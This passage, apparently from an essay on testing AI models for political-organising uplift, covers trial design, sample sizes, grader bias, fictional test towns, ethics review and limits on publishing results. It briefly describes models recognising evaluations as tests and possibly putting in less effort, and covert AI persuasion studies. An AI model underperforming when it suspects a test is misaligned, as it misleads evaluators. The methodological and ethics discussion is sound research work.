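An experiment could use the same fictional town to measure how much a model helps an organiser. Volunteers receive the town's posts and documents, a search engine and a handbook on organising. Half of them, chosen at random, also get the model. Each volunteer writes a plan, and experts judge whether each plan is sound without knowing which volunteers had the model.

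Suppose that 30% of the plans written without the model are sound, and the testers want to detect a rise to 50%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of people they need in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²,

where a is the share of sound plans without the model, b is the share with it and m is the average of the two. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. With a = 0.30, b = 0.50 and m = 0.40, the formula gives about 93 people per group, or 186 in all.

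Testers would need far more people to detect smaller effects, such as about 356 per group for a rise from 30% to 40%. Anthropic's trial on bioweapons had groups of eight to ten people, so it could have detected only a very large difference in a yes-or-no judgement like this, although detailed scores provide more information about each plan. Persuasion researchers already calculate sample sizes in advance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a calculation that found 1,050 participants were needed.

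The testers could also have the model write plans by itself, to see how much of the design work it can do without an organiser.

Grading mistakes make an effect harder to detect. If graders misjudge one plan in ten at random, they will report shares of 34% and 50% instead of 30% and 50%, and the trial will need about 148 people per group.

Grader bias towards good writing is worse. Suppose the model doesn't help, so 30% of the plans in each group are sound, but it makes its users' plans so fluent that graders approve a fifth of the unsound ones. Graders will then rate 44% of that group's plans as sound. Recruiting more people would only make the testers more confident in this false result.

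An editor could reduce this bias by putting every plan into the same plain format. The testers could also include polished plans with a fatal flaw, such as asking residents to speak at a meeting that the council has already moved, and check whether the graders notice. Li and colleagues had their participants answer the questions once before using any tool, partly because some people are good at making up convincing answers. Volunteers in the uplift trial could likewise write a short plan for a different town before using any tool.

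Even careful experts may be wrong about what brings people to a meeting. The testers could check for this by mixing in disguised plans from real campaigns whose turnout they know. If the experts can't tell the successful campaigns from the failures, the testers have little reason to trust their opinion of the other plans.

### What an invented town can't prove

A model may recognise that the town is invented, much as Anthropic's recent models often recognised its audits as tests. It might then put in less effort or try to work out what is being tested. Testers can make some towns look more artificial than others and compare the scores. A large difference would suggest that the model's suspicion is affecting the results, but similar scores wouldn't prove that it had treated any of the towns as real.

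A more basic objection is that fictional towns prove little even when the model treats them as real. Whoever writes the town decides which complaints exist and leaves enough clues to find them. In a real town, people joke, exaggerate, move away and keep quiet about what frightens them. A good score therefore depends on assumptions built into the test, as it does with the simulated platform of Olejnik and colleagues.

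A high score in the invented towns can't show that a real campaign would attract anyone. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy. If a new model finds three times as many hidden causes as the previous one in the same towns, it has probably improved at something useful. Testers could check this by running the models on responses to public consultations that officials have already analysed, provided the consultations are too recent to be in the models' training data. If the models that do best in the invented towns also do best on the real responses, the invented towns are measuring an ability that carries over to real data.

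### Real people who have agreed

To learn whether people would act, testers eventually need real participants, but they don't need to deceive the public. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert persuaders, participants all gave informed consent but didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. An Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the study. The Zurich researchers claimed that disclosure would have made their study impossible, but they overlooked the option of getting consent without telling participants whether they were talking to a model.

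Participants can also consent to a study that hides more from them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes conversations with a chatbot that had a secret incentive. The researchers avoided topics that could cause serious harm and revealed the incentive to all participants at the end.

A longer study of this kind could cover all five steps. For example, 200 volunteers could spend a month on a private forum that might include AI participants. The researchers could include one mildly annoying rule, such as withholding everyone's weekly payment until the last person finishes a survey. The model would have to notice the scattered complaints, trace them to the rule, and get people to attend an online meeting about it and return a week later. The volunteers would be real people acting on a real complaint, although a late study payment matters much less than docked wages and they would have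 no employer to fear.

An existing residents' group could go further and try out a model's plan in its own town, telling everyone it invited who was organising the campaign and that a model had helped. The trial would provide good evidence about honest organising, but not about what a hidden organiser could do.

### Ethics review

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare experiments like the one on Reddit to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In those trials, doctors control the dose, monitor the volunteers and try to stop the infection from spreading. Sen and colleagues say that online researchers who can't get individual consent should justify any deception to an oversight board and show that no less harmful method would work. The researchers should also keep people's exposure to a minimum,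 debrief them where possible, and get approval from the platform or its moderators.

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They might have refused this study, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that research participants provide a service and must be told about the risks, even low ones.

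US rules allow a review board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without it, and participants are told more afterwards where appropriate. A covert campaign in a real town would have great difficulty meeting these conditions. Unlike an infection, which doctors try to contain, a political campaign succeeds by spreading to people who never joined the study. If the town council cancelled a bus contract because of the campaign, debriefing residents would not reverse the vote.

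The Zurich committee could only give advice, and the lead researcher had left the university before the study began. For tests that need a model without its usual safeguards, the company or institute supplying it could require a board to approve the study first, and then any later change to the method. This would not have stopped the Zurich team, who used widely available models.

### Who should see the results

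The Zurich researchers never formally published their study, but much of it is public. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, which describes how the system worked. The moderators left many of the comments online because users had a right to read them in context, and Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed a public archive of them. Researchers who deceive the public can't expect to keep their material private, because the people they deceived have a strong claim to see it, whereas a test set in an invented town has no real residents who could make that claim.

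Researchers in other fields have also had to decide what to publish and when. In 2011 two teams of biologists made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board recommended that journals leave out details of the methods. The board supported publication in 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published. Computer security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish. This approach is harder to apply to grievances because they have no equivalent of a software patch, although a council that hears about the late buses early can sometimes do something about them.

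For tests of political organising, restrictions could depend on how directly each item would help someone run a manipulative campaign.

| Material | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| The design, sample sizes, baselines and scores for each step | Everyone |
| A few example towns that testers no longer use | Everyone |
| Current towns, their hidden complaints and the full grading criteria | The testers and independent evaluators |
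| Successful deceptive plans, and the instructions that produced them | A small test team, which deletes them after checking the results |
| Profiles of real residents | Nobody, because the testers should not create them |

Keeping the current towns private also stops later models from learning the answers in training. Publishing the scores for each step would show where a model fails, which the overall scores in Anthropic's campaign test don't do. Independent evaluators could check the private material and publish their own conclusions, including any disagreement with the company.

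A plan for an invented town can still be dangerous, because someone could change the names and use it in a real one. Testers can make this harder by giving the town unusual institutions, such as a transport committee chosen by lottery, so that the plan depends on rules few real towns have. But the more unusual the town, the less the results apply to ordinary ones. A model acting as an agent should also have access only to simulated email and social media, since it might otherwise start a real campaign.

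Keeping a test secret also makes its flaws harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues published all the code and replication materials for their large 2025 persuasion experiments, so other researchers can repeat the analysis and look for errors. If a company releases only a reassuring summary of a test, outsiders can't do this, and they may not learn that the model failed only because the town in the test was badly written.
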